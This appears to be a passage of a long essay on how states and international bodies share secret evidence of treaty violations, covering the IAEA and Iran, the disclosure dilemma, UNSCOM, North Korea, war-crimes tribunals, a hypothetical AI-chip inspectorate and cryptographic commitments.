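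### Who has to prove what

Much of the quarrel came from mixing two conclusions that need different burdens of proof. The IAEA wanted to be able to assure its members that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. A state that wants this assurance has to open its records and sites, and the agency may withhold that assurance while serious questions remain. Iran had hidden nuclear work before, and the UN Security Council had ordered it to cooperate, so it was reasonable to expect more than a denial.

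Anyone who accuses a state of developing a nuclear weapon should have to prove it. Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, an Iranian commentary, argues that anyone can collect Farsi texts, seals and signatures, and that none of the alleged studies showed Iran using nuclear material. The commentary is partisan, but the IAEA had reported in 2008 that it had not detected nuclear material in connection with the studies. Iran's failure to disprove the papers was a reason to withhold assurance, but it did not prove that the papers were true.

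ElBaradei tried to keep these two conclusions apart. While he was in charge, the IAEA said in its *Press Statement* (2009) that it had "no concrete proof" of a weapons programme. Some member states were then accusing him of hiding evidence, and he called the accusations politically motivated and baseless. His successor, Yukiya Amano, published the detailed annex two years later. An unnamed former official told Porter that Amano had promised Washington he would publish it in return for support in his election. Porter gives no second source. Hibbs, who is more sympathetic, calls publication a calculated risk.

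Russia attacked the agency's methods and began calling them "intelligence-driven". According to Hibbs, it feared that the United States could use bad information as a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had allies and interests. It was also unhappy about how the agency had handled information on the foreign expert, a veteran of the Soviet weapons complex. Russia was not a neutral critic, but its demand that the agency be ready to defend secret evidence before its members was sensible regardless.

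The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" in a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. It found that some activities continued later, but that none went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

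The assessment was milder than many of Iran's accusers had expected, but it contradicted Iran's denials. It did not certify the alleged studies documents as genuine, and their weight as evidence varied by subject. The agency could compare the material on detonators with Iran's own statements, but it had received nothing new since 2011 on preparations for a nuclear test or on the warhead's firing system. The case that Iran once had an organised programme is much stronger than the case that every page describing it is genuine.

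### The archive from Tehran

The IAEA's Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, but the dispute resumed in April 2018, when Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced that Israeli agents had taken tens of thousands of pages and many computer files from a warehouse in Tehran. The material included plans and photographs from the same programme as the alleged studies. Israel gave material to the IAEA and allied governments and let selected journalists and researchers, including a group from Harvard, examine part of it. The US government said the material was authentic, while Iran called it a fabrication.

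The archive added far more detail about what Iran had planned before 2004. It did less to satisfy people who had doubted the earlier papers, because it too came from a government with a stake in the dispute that chose what outsiders could see. Inspectors' own evidence was harder to dismiss. From 2019 they found particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, which anyone who thought Israel had forged the archive also had to explain.

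In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. To reach that finding, the Board did not have to decide whether any particular page in the archive or the alleged studies was authentic. The particles did not show how far Iran had got in developing a warhead, or whether it had meant to build one after 2003.

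### The accused state's right to answer

Iran could make its most effective rebuttal, on the Kimia Maadan letter, because it was able to compare the agency's copy with a document in its own files. It could not do this with most of the papers. An accused government knows which office issued a letter, what its file numbers looked like and whether the man who signed it was abroad that week. If the government is innocent, such details are the best evidence anyone could have, but it needs time with a full copy to find them.

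If the government is guilty, the same copy may lead it to the source. A distribution list or a handwritten note can narrow the suspects to a few people. In one of the accounts of how the papers left Iran, the government arrested the German agent. A guilty government also learns what it needs to hide. The work at Parchin began after inspectors asked to see a particular building, even though they had not given Iran a document when they asked.

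As a compromise, the IAEA showed Iran slides but kept the copies. This protected the supplier better than it served Iran, which could read the allegations but could not test the files behind them. ElBaradei's idea of releasing only papers without weapons secrets would have helped, but such papers may still identify the person who copied them, so the supplier would need to check each page for both dangers.

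A verification body could refuse to publish a finding against a state until that state has had a fair chance to examine the pages the finding relies on. The state might see them under supervision, with identifying details removed, for weeks instead of three days, and could ask the body to check specific features of the original. If the supplier refuses even this, inspectors can still use a page to choose a site to visit or prepare a question, but they should base their finding on what they learn from the visit or the answer.

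## Why states hold evidence back

The governments that held papers on Iran's nuclear work at least gave them to the IAEA, but often a government shares nothing. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials kept quiet, even though they recognised that going public would help other countries stop or punish Pakistan. In the 1990s Washington helped set up and fund a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, then refused to give it intelligence linking senior leaders to the crimes. The lead prosecutor complained that he would not be able to indict those leaders.

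In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson use both cases to introduce the "disclosure dilemma", which a state faces when it wants others to know about a violation but would suffer if the accused learned how the state had found out.

### The argument step by step

1. Evidence that is good enough to convince outsiders usually reveals something about how its owner got it.
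2. The accused then adapts. It changes its phones, arrests the informant or hides the site.
3. The owner therefore often keeps quiet, even though it wants the violator punished.
4. A trusted body that can keep secrets could check the evidence and act on it without spreading it.
5. States will therefore tell such a body more, and potential violators will have more reason to fear discovery.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 illustrates the first two steps. President Kennedy's government published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won him support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. In March 1963, a CIA memo complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

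Some secrets create no dilemma. If the accused already knows about the satellite overhead, or can't afford to move its plant underground, publishing the evidence does the owner little harm. There is also no dilemma if the evidence incriminates a friend, because the owner doesn't want to expose the violation.

Carnegie and Carson think that publishing a conclusion without the details usually fails, because inspectors need details to check a claim and the accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome. After the Niger affair, few governments would accept an American conclusion on trust. A state can instead show the evidence only to close allies, but they may be too few. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

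An accused state may also be reluctant to share evidence. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry, and Canada held back much of the company information that might have cleared it. Other governments may be unable to tell an innocent state that is protecting its secrets from a guilty one.

Carnegie and Carson compare a suitable intermediary to a bank vault. The intermediary must be able to protect the evidence it receives and have a reputation for judging it fairly. It does not have to be leak-proof. One official they interviewed said members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but those systems still kept most other states out.

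A state can gain by sharing evidence with a body that might leak it. Suppose, for illustration, that an informant is worth 100 to the state that runs him, and exposing the violation is worth 30. If publishing the evidence would certainly identify him, the state loses 70 by publishing. If it instead tells a body that has a 10% chance of identifying him, the expected loss is 10 and the state comes out 20 ahead. At a 40% chance, the expected loss is 40 and the state would do better to say nothing.

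### Did better protection bring more evidence?

The IAEA's rules on secrecy are older than its regular use of intelligence. Its Statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their work. The model additional protocol of 1997 commits the agency to a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, with rules on handling information, conditions of employment and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board approves this regime and reviews it periodically. The protocol specifically mentions commercial, technological and industrial secrets, so it was written to protect inspected states as well as those supplying intelligence.

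*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) concludes that strengthening the IAEA's ability to protect intelligence led states to share more of it and led to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Carnegie and Carson assembled new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and examined the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. Their replication data include documents from the CIA, the IAEA and several archives of declassified records. The nuclear chapter of their book, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), presents the same finding, so it is not independent confirmation.

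The book compares what states did before and after an organisation adopted a confidentiality system. At the IAEA, other things changed at about the same time, notably the Board's attitude to outside information after the discoveries in Iraq. Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War made the agency's reforms politically possible, but it might also have made governments more willing to share intelligence, however the agency protected it.

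The records may also be misleading. If a briefing in 1985 was spoken and never written down, or is still classified, it would look as if nothing had been said. A fall in the number of suspected facilities could mean that governments built fewer or that they hid them better. Some governments had their own reasons to stop. South Africa, for instance, gave up its bombs as apartheid was ending.

Related research on trade makes the general argument more believable. It reports that companies' sensitive data reached the World Trade Organization more often after the organization improved its protection of such data. The end of the Cold War is a less obvious explanation for that increase than for the change at the IAEA. It is reasonable to think that confidentiality helps, but how much of the IAEA change it explains is much less certain.

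A vault also doesn't protect copies held elsewhere. Perfect secrecy at the IAEA would not have stopped another country's officials from leaking the disputed Iranian graph.

### When publicity might spread the problem

A government with no source to protect may still want to keep a violation secret. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing cheats can weaken the rules they broke. Other states may learn that cheating is more common than they thought and conclude that it would do little harm to their own reputations (the "pessimism mechanism"). A neighbour may also learn that it is in danger and arm itself in response (the "threat mechanism").

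Their formal model has three states. An enforcer, such as the United States, discovers that state A is building a bomb, but state B does not know. B would get some benefit, *b*, from having a bomb regardless of what A does, and extra security, *d*, from matching A if A has one. It would also lose something it values, *w*, by breaking the rule. If *r* is the probability B gives to A's having a secret bomb, the condition for B to keep to the rule can be written as:

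w > b + r × d

Suppose *w* is 5, *b* is 2 and *d* is 4. If B is certain that A is arming, the right-hand side is 6 and B arms too. If B thinks there is a 50% chance, the right-hand side is 4 and B holds back. B's threshold for arming is a probability of 75%. The enforcer can therefore gain by leaving B in doubt, even if B is already suspicious.

Carnegie and Carson expect an enforcer to hide a violation only when it cannot make the violator stop and another state would follow the violator's example if it knew. If pressure would make the violator give up, publicity removes the other state's reason to arm. If the other state would keep to the rule anyway, the enforcer risks little by disclosing the violation and avoids the embarrassment of being caught in a cover-up.

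The equation captures the threat mechanism but not the pessimism mechanism. For simplicity, the model has no link between how many others obey the rule and the value B places on obeying it, and pessimism is supposed to work through that link. The case for the pessimism mechanism therefore rests on the historical evidence.

### Thirteen nuclear cases

That evidence comes from how the United States handled secret nuclear programmes after 1967. Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to establish what officials expected to happen and whether they shared what they knew. They sorted 13 cases as follows, counting Iraq twice.

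| | Washington expected the state to give way | Washington expected it to resist |
|---|---|---|
| High risk that others would follow | Revealed: North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |
| Low risk that others would follow | Revealed: Algeria, Libya | Revealed: Brazil, Argentina |

US silence about Israel's nuclear programme is the clearest example of concealment. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Officials feared that if this became public, Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection or seek their own bombs, and countries further away would refuse to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that July that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September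 Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal secret.

South Korea depended on the United States for trade, loans and military protection, so American officials expected pressure to work. They consulted countries that might sell South Korea nuclear equipment, leaked information to newspapers and threatened to cut military aid. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a plant that could have separated plutonium, and that December it suspended its weapons programme.

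Washington expected Brazil to resist, but it saw Argentina, the neighbour most likely to respond, as Brazil's rival rather than its enemy. Brazil and Argentina had been talking about nuclear matters since 1967. The United States revealed what it knew about Brazil's programme, which annoyed both South American governments enough to bring them closer together.

All 13 cases fit the theory, which is impressive, although Carnegie and Carson's broad definition of publicity helps. It includes telling another government in private, so South Korea would have counted as a public case even without the leaks. Pakistan is also a weak test, as they concede, because Washington had other reasons to protect it. They reject the idea that the United States simply shielded its allies, since neither India nor Iraq was one. They left out Iran because its case was still open, and Yugoslavia because key American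 documents were still classified.

The documents are better evidence of what officials feared than of what publicity would have done. A 1975 CIA study recommended delaying new "nuclear debuts" to slow proliferation, and another assessment a decade later credited this approach with limiting the damage. But the New York Times had reported in 1970 that Israel probably had the bomb or its parts, and Japan still ratified the NPT in 1976, as did Egypt in 1981. This suggests that other states could tolerate a great deal of suspicion. It does not refute the theory that nuclear debuts speed proliferation, because Israel never confirmed the report and some doubt remained.

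Concealment has a drawback even when it works. If B knows that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, it can no longer take silence as a sign that A is complying. In the numerical example, a reputation for hiding violations might raise B's suspicion from 50% to 80%, and B would then arm even if A had done nothing. Carnegie and Carson therefore also model a monitor, such as the IAEA, that cannot hide what it finds. States could trust its silence more, but it would have to reveal even the violations that might set off an arms race.

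### Silence that a vault cannot cure

Carnegie and Carson's two arguments lead to different advice. A confidential channel may persuade a government to share evidence if it is silent because it fears for an informant. The channel makes little difference when the government does not want the violation exposed, since inspectors who acted on the tip might report the violation to their agency's member states. American policy on Israel in 1969 would have been the same however well the IAEA could protect secrets.

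It can be hard to tell which fear led a state to withhold evidence in a particular case. Pakistan is an example in both arguments, and officials could easily have had both fears at once. The distinction matters to anyone designing a verification body, because a government with excellent intelligence might still share nothing after the body has spent heavily on secure rooms and computers.

The government also chooses which violations to report. Suppose that it knows of four hidden plants, two belonging to rivals and two to allies, and tells inspectors only about the rivals' plants. The inspectors visit both sites and confirm the reports. Their findings are true, but give the false impression that only the rivals are cheating. Carnegie and Carson expect this behaviour, and acknowledge that confidential sharing gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. An organisation cannot correct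 the imbalance by checking each tip more carefully, because the imbalance comes from the violations that the government did not report.

An international organisation can reduce its dependence on a few states' intelligence by using more suppliers and developing its own expertise. The IAEA, for instance, has hired specialists in satellite imagery, who can look at countries that nobody has accused. An organisation can also earn trust by rejecting bad information from powerful members, as the IAEA did with the Niger papers. But it will still know far less about the friends of states with good intelligence services than about their enemies.

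### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran into a more serious danger than influence over which tips inspectors receive. The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and governments supplied it with intelligence, staff and equipment. But the Iraqi organisations that helped hide weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who eavesdropped on them to find weapons would also learn about his security.

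UNSCOM listened to the security units. According to Time, Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and leading inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide scanners that could pick up the units' radio and mobile phone calls. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks, and the British helped decipher the results. By the end of 1997, Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, and his colleagues worried that an Iraqi search would find the equipment.

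Ritter and Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, insisted that the UN had controlled this operation. In a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, Ritter said his team would "dump" anything it heard about Saddam's personal safety. He also said this arrangement ended in March 1998, when the United States pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping and took over the eavesdropping.

In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio messages, but said UNSCOM had asked for this and UN resolutions called for such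 help. Officials said Washington gave Butler and his American deputy the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept other material. They blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard both its weapons and its regime.

In a quotation collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy, Butler denied that UNSCOM had helped anyone spy: "Are we spies? Absolutely not." His denial and the administration's account can both be sincere, because Butler may have asked only for help finding weapons, while the Americans, who controlled the recordings, found other uses for them.

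A worse allegation followed in March. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that for three years American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN inspection teams to spy on Iraq's military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. He cited US government employees and documents. UNSCOM gained nothing from the operation. Ekeus, Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly.

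The evidence is stronger for the radio interception, which the administration admitted while disputing only its purpose, than for the secret use of inspection teams, which rests on Gellman's sources. Vest and Madsen (1999) point out that early reports also differed on details. In one, a single CIA spy installed an automatic listening device in Baghdad, while in another, several military intelligence officers planted bugs. William Arkin, a military analyst, later gave some support to the general charge. In a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel, he says that Annan's office hired him in 1998 to look into the allegations and that "UNSCOM was being used".

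UNSCOM was already in serious trouble before these revelations, though Vest and Madsen think they killed it. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors had left before the December air strikes. The Arms Control Association's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* attributes the commission's apparent demise to Iraq's refusal to disarm and a widening split in the Security Council. But the spying reports made it harder to send the same inspectors back. Officials also worried that the reports could damage other UN disarmament work, according to Crossette (1999) in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than being on loan from governments.

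The system Carnegie and Carson describe for keeping shared intelligence confidential protects the state that supplies it. UNSCOM's experience shows that the inspected state needs protection too, because inspectors can keep an informant's name secret while their equipment sends the host's secrets abroad. Saddam had obstructed the inspectors for years and stood to gain from accusing them of spying, but after 1999 even a government with no forbidden weapons had good reason to ask whether other states would use inspections to eavesdrop on it.

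## Sharing evidence without exposing its source

A government facing the disclosure dilemma has options between publishing everything and saying nothing. It can remove the details that would reveal its source, or share them but restrict how the recipient uses them. Either way, the recipient has fewer ways to test the evidence, which helps dishonest suppliers as well as honest ones.

### Giving less away

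An intelligence officer sanitises a report by removing or blurring details that would reveal how her service obtained it. Suppose an informant reports, "On 4 March Dr K. told five of us that the site would have 812 centrifuges by June." The officer might pass this on as "The site will have several hundred centrifuges by the middle of the year." An inspector can still compare that with satellite pictures and with the country's purchases of centrifuge parts. But she can't check travel records to see whether Dr K. was abroad on 4 March, and that kind of check helped to expose Curveball.

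The shorter version may still endanger the informant if only six people know the plan. Dr K. could also have told each of them a different number to see which one leaked, so the officer was right to round 812. But she also presented something Dr K. had said as a fact. A dishonest supplier can make the same change deliberately, and can use sanitising as an excuse to leave out names and dates that might expose a false story.

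A satellite's owner can lower the resolution of a picture to hide how sharp the satellite's cameras are. If each pixel of the original covers 10 centimetres of ground and each pixel of the released copy covers 50, a three-metre door shrinks from 30 pixels across to six. The recipient can still recognise buildings, roads and earthworks, but perhaps not the pipes that would show what a building is for. The accused may still work out the time of day from the shadows, and then which satellite was overhead. Blurring also helps a forger, because it can hide traces of editing.

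The recipient can sometimes avoid these problems by buying its own picture. Researchers at King's College London bought commercial images of Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre, for £1,500 each. The Independent reported that comparing one from 1986 with one from 1990 revealed a large amount of construction at a laboratory that US sources believed was a secret plutonium plant. A commercial picture reveals nothing about secret satellites, and the recipient doesn't have to trust the accuser's copy.

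A government protects its source best by sharing only its conclusion, such as "We are confident that this site enriches uranium." The accused learns only that somebody suspects the site. But the recipient can check only whether the conclusion fits what it already knows and how often the supplier has been right before. A lying supplier doesn't need to forge a document and can later claim to have made an honest mistake. Britain asked the CIA for this kind of trust over the African uranium claim in 2002.

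### Setting conditions

A supplier can also show a document without handing it over. Its official brings the papers to a guarded room, lets the inspectors read them and takes them away. The inspectors can check names, dates and technical content, but they can't test the ink or the file data, or reread a page when they learn something new. Baute's team would have struggled to compare the Niger papers with genuine letters without copies of the papers.

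The accused learns nothing from such a viewing unless someone leaks what was shown. A dishonest supplier can rush the readers, leave out pages or bring an altered version to a later viewing. A cryptographic commitment, which fixes a document's content without revealing it, would expose the alteration.

Under originator control, the recipient keeps a copy but may not pass it on without the supplier's consent. The recipient's staff can test the document for as long as they like, but the supplier can stop them from consulting an outside expert about it or questioning the accused. While the document stays secret, the accused cannot use its text to identify the source. A dishonest supplier can use its veto to withhold pages that clear a rival while releasing pages that incriminate it.

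If a recipient agrees to use information only as a lead, the recipient does not have to vouch for it. Inspectors go to the site and report what they find, so people who distrust the supplier can still accept the result. However, the accused sees where the inspectors want to go and may ask who knew about that site. Inspectors can make it harder to tell which building they suspect by asking to visit five when they suspect only one, if they have the time and the right to do so.

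A dishonest supplier might use a false tip to get inspectors into a rival's legitimate secret site, or plant evidence there before they arrive. The supplier risks little embarrassment if nobody publishes the tip, so an inspectorate should keep its own record of how each supplier's tips turn out.

### The satellite pictures of North Korea

In February 1993 the IAEA showed its Board of Governors satellite pictures that it had used as a lead in North Korea. US intelligence had supplied them, but Blix, then the agency's head, named the supplier only as "a third party". His briefing to the UN Security Council that April explains how the agency had used the pictures (IAEA, 1993).

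Inspectors already had evidence of their own. In May 1992 North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. When inspectors analysed samples of the plutonium and the waste, they found that the waste had not come from separating that plutonium. Blix compared the two to gloves that don't match. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The results also suggested several operations, but inspectors could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A former inspector told PNNL that the North Koreans had allowed the sampling because they did not know how much it could reveal.

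The inspectors therefore wanted to find the missing waste. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials visit two sites at Yongbyon that the agency suspected of holding waste. They decided that one site was unrelated to nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. At the other they saw military equipment in what their hosts called a one-storey building.

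The pictures contradicted this description. Some, taken during the building's construction, showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Its layout strongly suggested a store for nuclear waste. Others, from autumn 1992, showed North Korea covering a second site with earth. It had also erased the road to the site and planted trees and shrubs. The IAEA's experts found the layout very similar to that of a waste site at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad, which the agency knew from its work in Iraq. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies the two places as Building 500 and the "Old Waste Site".

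North Korea said both sites were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). This was a good answer because, although the United States could in principle have altered a picture, it had no control over what the inspectors found in North Korea's waste.

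The Board met from 22 to 25 February and saw the pictures in closed session, along with a detailed account of the inconsistencies. On the last day it adopted without a vote a resolution calling access to both sites and to further information "essential and urgent". It gave Blix a month to report back. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and four days later it accused some IAEA officials of joining a hostile country's plot. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

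The Board based its decision on North Korea's refusal of access and on the agency's resulting inability to verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. It could defend both points without asking anyone to trust a secret picture. It did not find that the two sites contained nuclear waste, and the inspectors never got the samples from there that they had hoped would provide evidence. North Korea also learned that satellites had photographed the building before the lower storey disappeared from view, so the next time it could put up a cover before it started digging.

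### Confidential evidence in court

Courts have a harder problem with secret evidence, because a defendant is entitled to see the evidence against him and any that helps him. Washington refused to give some of its intelligence to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The tribunal tried to reassure suppliers of intelligence through Rule 70 of its rules of procedure, and its judges added the rule's main protection in October 1994.

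The ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002) explains that the rule protects information that a government gives the prosecutor in confidence and that she uses solely to generate new evidence. She may not reveal the information or its origin without the government's consent. If the government agrees to its use at trial, she must disclose it to the accused beforehand. The judges cannot then order the government to produce more, and a witness who presents the information may refuse to answer questions about it on grounds of confidentiality. But the judges may exclude the evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighs its value.

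This rule gives suppliers a lot of control. The judges may check that information was provided in confidence, but they can also accept the prosecutor's word. Later rulings in the IRMCT's *Rule 70 material* make clear that suppliers do not have to justify their concerns (the IRMCT took over the tribunal's remaining work). The prosecutor also may not give the material to a defendant in another case without the supplier's consent.

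The tribunal twice considered applying the rule to evidence from Wesley Clark, an American general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe. In 2002 its appeal judges held that Rule 70 could protect his evidence against Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, even if prosecutors could have found him without his government's help. But the SENSE Center reported that the judges in a later trial of Milan Milutinović and five others refused to hear Clark because the US government had restricted cross-examination. The defence would have needed approval to widen its questions. According to the IRMCT's *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70*, the trial judges objected that seeking approval would force the defence to reveal its plans in advance. The prosecution appealed in 2007 and lost.

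At the Rwanda tribunal, the United States asked for similar limits on the questioning of one of its former ambassadors. The ICTR's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal* lists the US conditions, which allowed questions about his credibility only if the answers would not reveal confidential information. Judges who accept such a condition may be unable to tell how the witness knows what he claims to know. When the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to hear Clark in the Milutinović trial, secrecy hurt the prosecution, which lost a witness, rather than the defendants, who could not have tested his evidence properly.

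### How secrecy stopped the Lubanga trial

Rule 70 influenced the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague. Article 54(3)(e) lets the prosecutor promise not to disclose material that he obtains in confidence and "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". But Article 67(2) requires him to give the defence any evidence he believes tends to show innocence, reduce guilt or undermine the prosecution's case. In 2008 the two provisions conflicted in the case of Thomas Lubanga.

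Lubanga had led a political movement with an armed wing in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The prosecutor charged him with recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight in 2002 and 2003. Less than two weeks before the trial was due, the prosecutor told the judges that he could not disclose 207 items of evidence. According to the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), about 95 might have helped to clear Lubanga or reduce his guilt, and the other 112 were relevant to preparing his defence. The UN had supplied 156 of the 207. The withheld evidence included indications that Lubanga had tried to demobilise child soldiers and had too little command over the people who committed the crimes.

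Most of the suppliers would not even let the judges read the documents, although the judges had promised to keep them confidential. The judges saw only 32 items, in censored versions. For 33 others, the UN offered to discuss giving them "elements of information" instead of the documents. The judges objected that they would then have to rely on the prosecutor's opinion of what was helpful to Lubanga. The prosecutor said that none of the withheld evidence would affect the verdict. The judges replied that only they could decide this, after reading the originals in full, and on 13 June they halted the trial.

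The judges blamed the prosecutor for what they called a "wholesale and serious abuse" of Article 54(3)(e). His office had admitted that it never meant to use the UN's material only for leads. It wanted to get the documents quickly, choose the ones it might use as evidence and then ask for permission. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) records that, according to the defence, agreements under that article covered about 55% of the prosecutor's material from the Congo investigation.

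The prosecutor had a reasonable excuse. The suppliers of his documents were working in a country at war and wanted to protect their staff. He had also collected much of the material before choosing whom to charge, so he could not have known which pages would help a particular defendant. The appeal judges accepted that he might be unable to predict how he would use confidential material, but in October they still upheld the halt. They were particularly concerned that he had promised to keep the documents even from the court.

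Their ruling requires the trial judges to read such material without the defence present and decide whether the prosecutor would normally have to disclose it. If so, he should ask the supplier for consent. The judges can't overrule a refusal, but they must consider whether anything else could make the trial fair. The prosecutor had suggested finding similar evidence elsewhere, providing a summary, agreeing the relevant facts with the defence or dropping a charge.

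The deadlock ended when the suppliers agreed to let the judges read everything. An earlier offer had failed in September, partly because it left unclear what would happen to documents from non-governmental organisations, as the International Law Observer's *Trial Chamber maintains stay of proceedings in Lubanga case* explains. In November the judges let the case resume because the reasons for the halt had "fallen away", according to the International Criminal Court's *Stay of proceedings in the Lubanga case is lifted*. The trial opened on 26 January 2009, seven months late, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

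A verification body could make the same mistake. Suppose a government gives inspectors 500 pages about a suspected weapons plant, one of which says that the plant makes fertiliser. If the inspectors have promised not to show the pages to anyone, they can't give that page to the accused or tell their own board why they doubt the rest. Before accepting such material, inspectors should insist that at least one independent reviewer be allowed to read all of it.

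### One site, three sources

An AI inspectorate would also depend on leads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on keeping AI chips with more combined computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. States would search for hidden chips through their own intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of sites that one party suspects).

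Suppose such an agreement is in force and country B suspects that a warehouse in country A hides a large AI cluster. B has a satellite image, an intercepted phone call and an insider's memo. The likelihood ratios in the table are invented.

| What B has | What B can safely release | Ratio with the original | Ratio with the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp satellite image of 40 cooling units and a new power line | A commercial image that shows the cooling units less clearly | 4 | 3 |
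| A recording of an engineer who tells a supplier that the AI chips must stay on during repairs | A statement that "a source reports large computers at this site" | 20 | 2 |
| A memo that counts 6,000 chips and lists its six readers | The warehouse's address and the floor where the chips stand | 25 | 2 |

If an inspector starts with a 2% probability, or odds of 1 to 49, the originals multiply the odds by 4 × 20 × 25 = 2,000, which raises the probability to about 98%. The released versions multiply the odds by only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which raises it to about 20%.

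B loses little by substituting the image, since the cooling units are still visible. Most of the loss comes from the call and the memo. If B released the recording, experts could compare the voice with the engineer's, but he would recognise his own words, and A would change its phones. If B released the memo, A would have only six readers to investigate. Disclosing even the figure of 6,000 might be dangerous, because A could have put a different number in each copy.

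The inspector also can't tell whether the call and the memo are independent. The engineer may have been repeating what he had read in the memo, and B has removed the wording that might reveal this. If she cautiously counts the two as a single report, the released evidence multiplies the odds by only 6, and her estimate falls to 11%. B could help by telling her whether the engineer had read the memo.

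Either estimate is too low to justify an accusation but high enough to justify a visit. If A lets inspectors in and they count thousands of chips, they can prove the breach without mentioning any of B's evidence. Using secret evidence only as a lead works when it produces independent evidence like this.

This approach fails if A refuses entry and the inspectors have no other evidence. Suppose a guilty state would refuse 90% of the time, and an innocent state with other secrets in the warehouse would refuse 30% of the time. A refusal then triples the odds that A is guilty, raising an initial estimate of 20% to about 43%, but the inspectors can't publish their reason for choosing this warehouse. If A was obliged to admit them, they can report the refusal as a breach, as the IAEA did with North Korea. Otherwise they need more information from B.

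Before the inspectors ask for access, B should therefore decide what it would release if A refused. It might keep the memo secret while the insider was still in A, but agree to play the recording to the inspectorate's board. By then B might lose less by revealing the recording, because a guilty A would probably have changed its phones as soon as the inspectors asked about the warehouse.

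## What cryptography can prove about a secret document

A government that refuses to show a document today can publish a cryptographic commitment to it, then prove later that it had the document at the time and has not changed it since. Related methods can show which server sent a leaked email, or that an anonymous informant belongs to a particular organisation.

### Sealing a document

Commitments use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash or recover a file from its hash.

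1. The holder takes the document, *m*, and picks a long random number, *r*.
2. It computes c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function, and publishes *c*.
3. Later, it reveals *m* and *r*.
4. Anyone can then recompute H(m, r) and check that the result is *c*.

The random number *r* stops outsiders from working out the document's contents by guessing. If the document only named one of 10,000 towns and was hashed without *r*, a rival could hash all 10,000 names and see which one gave *c*. With *r* included, the rival would have to guess *r* as well.

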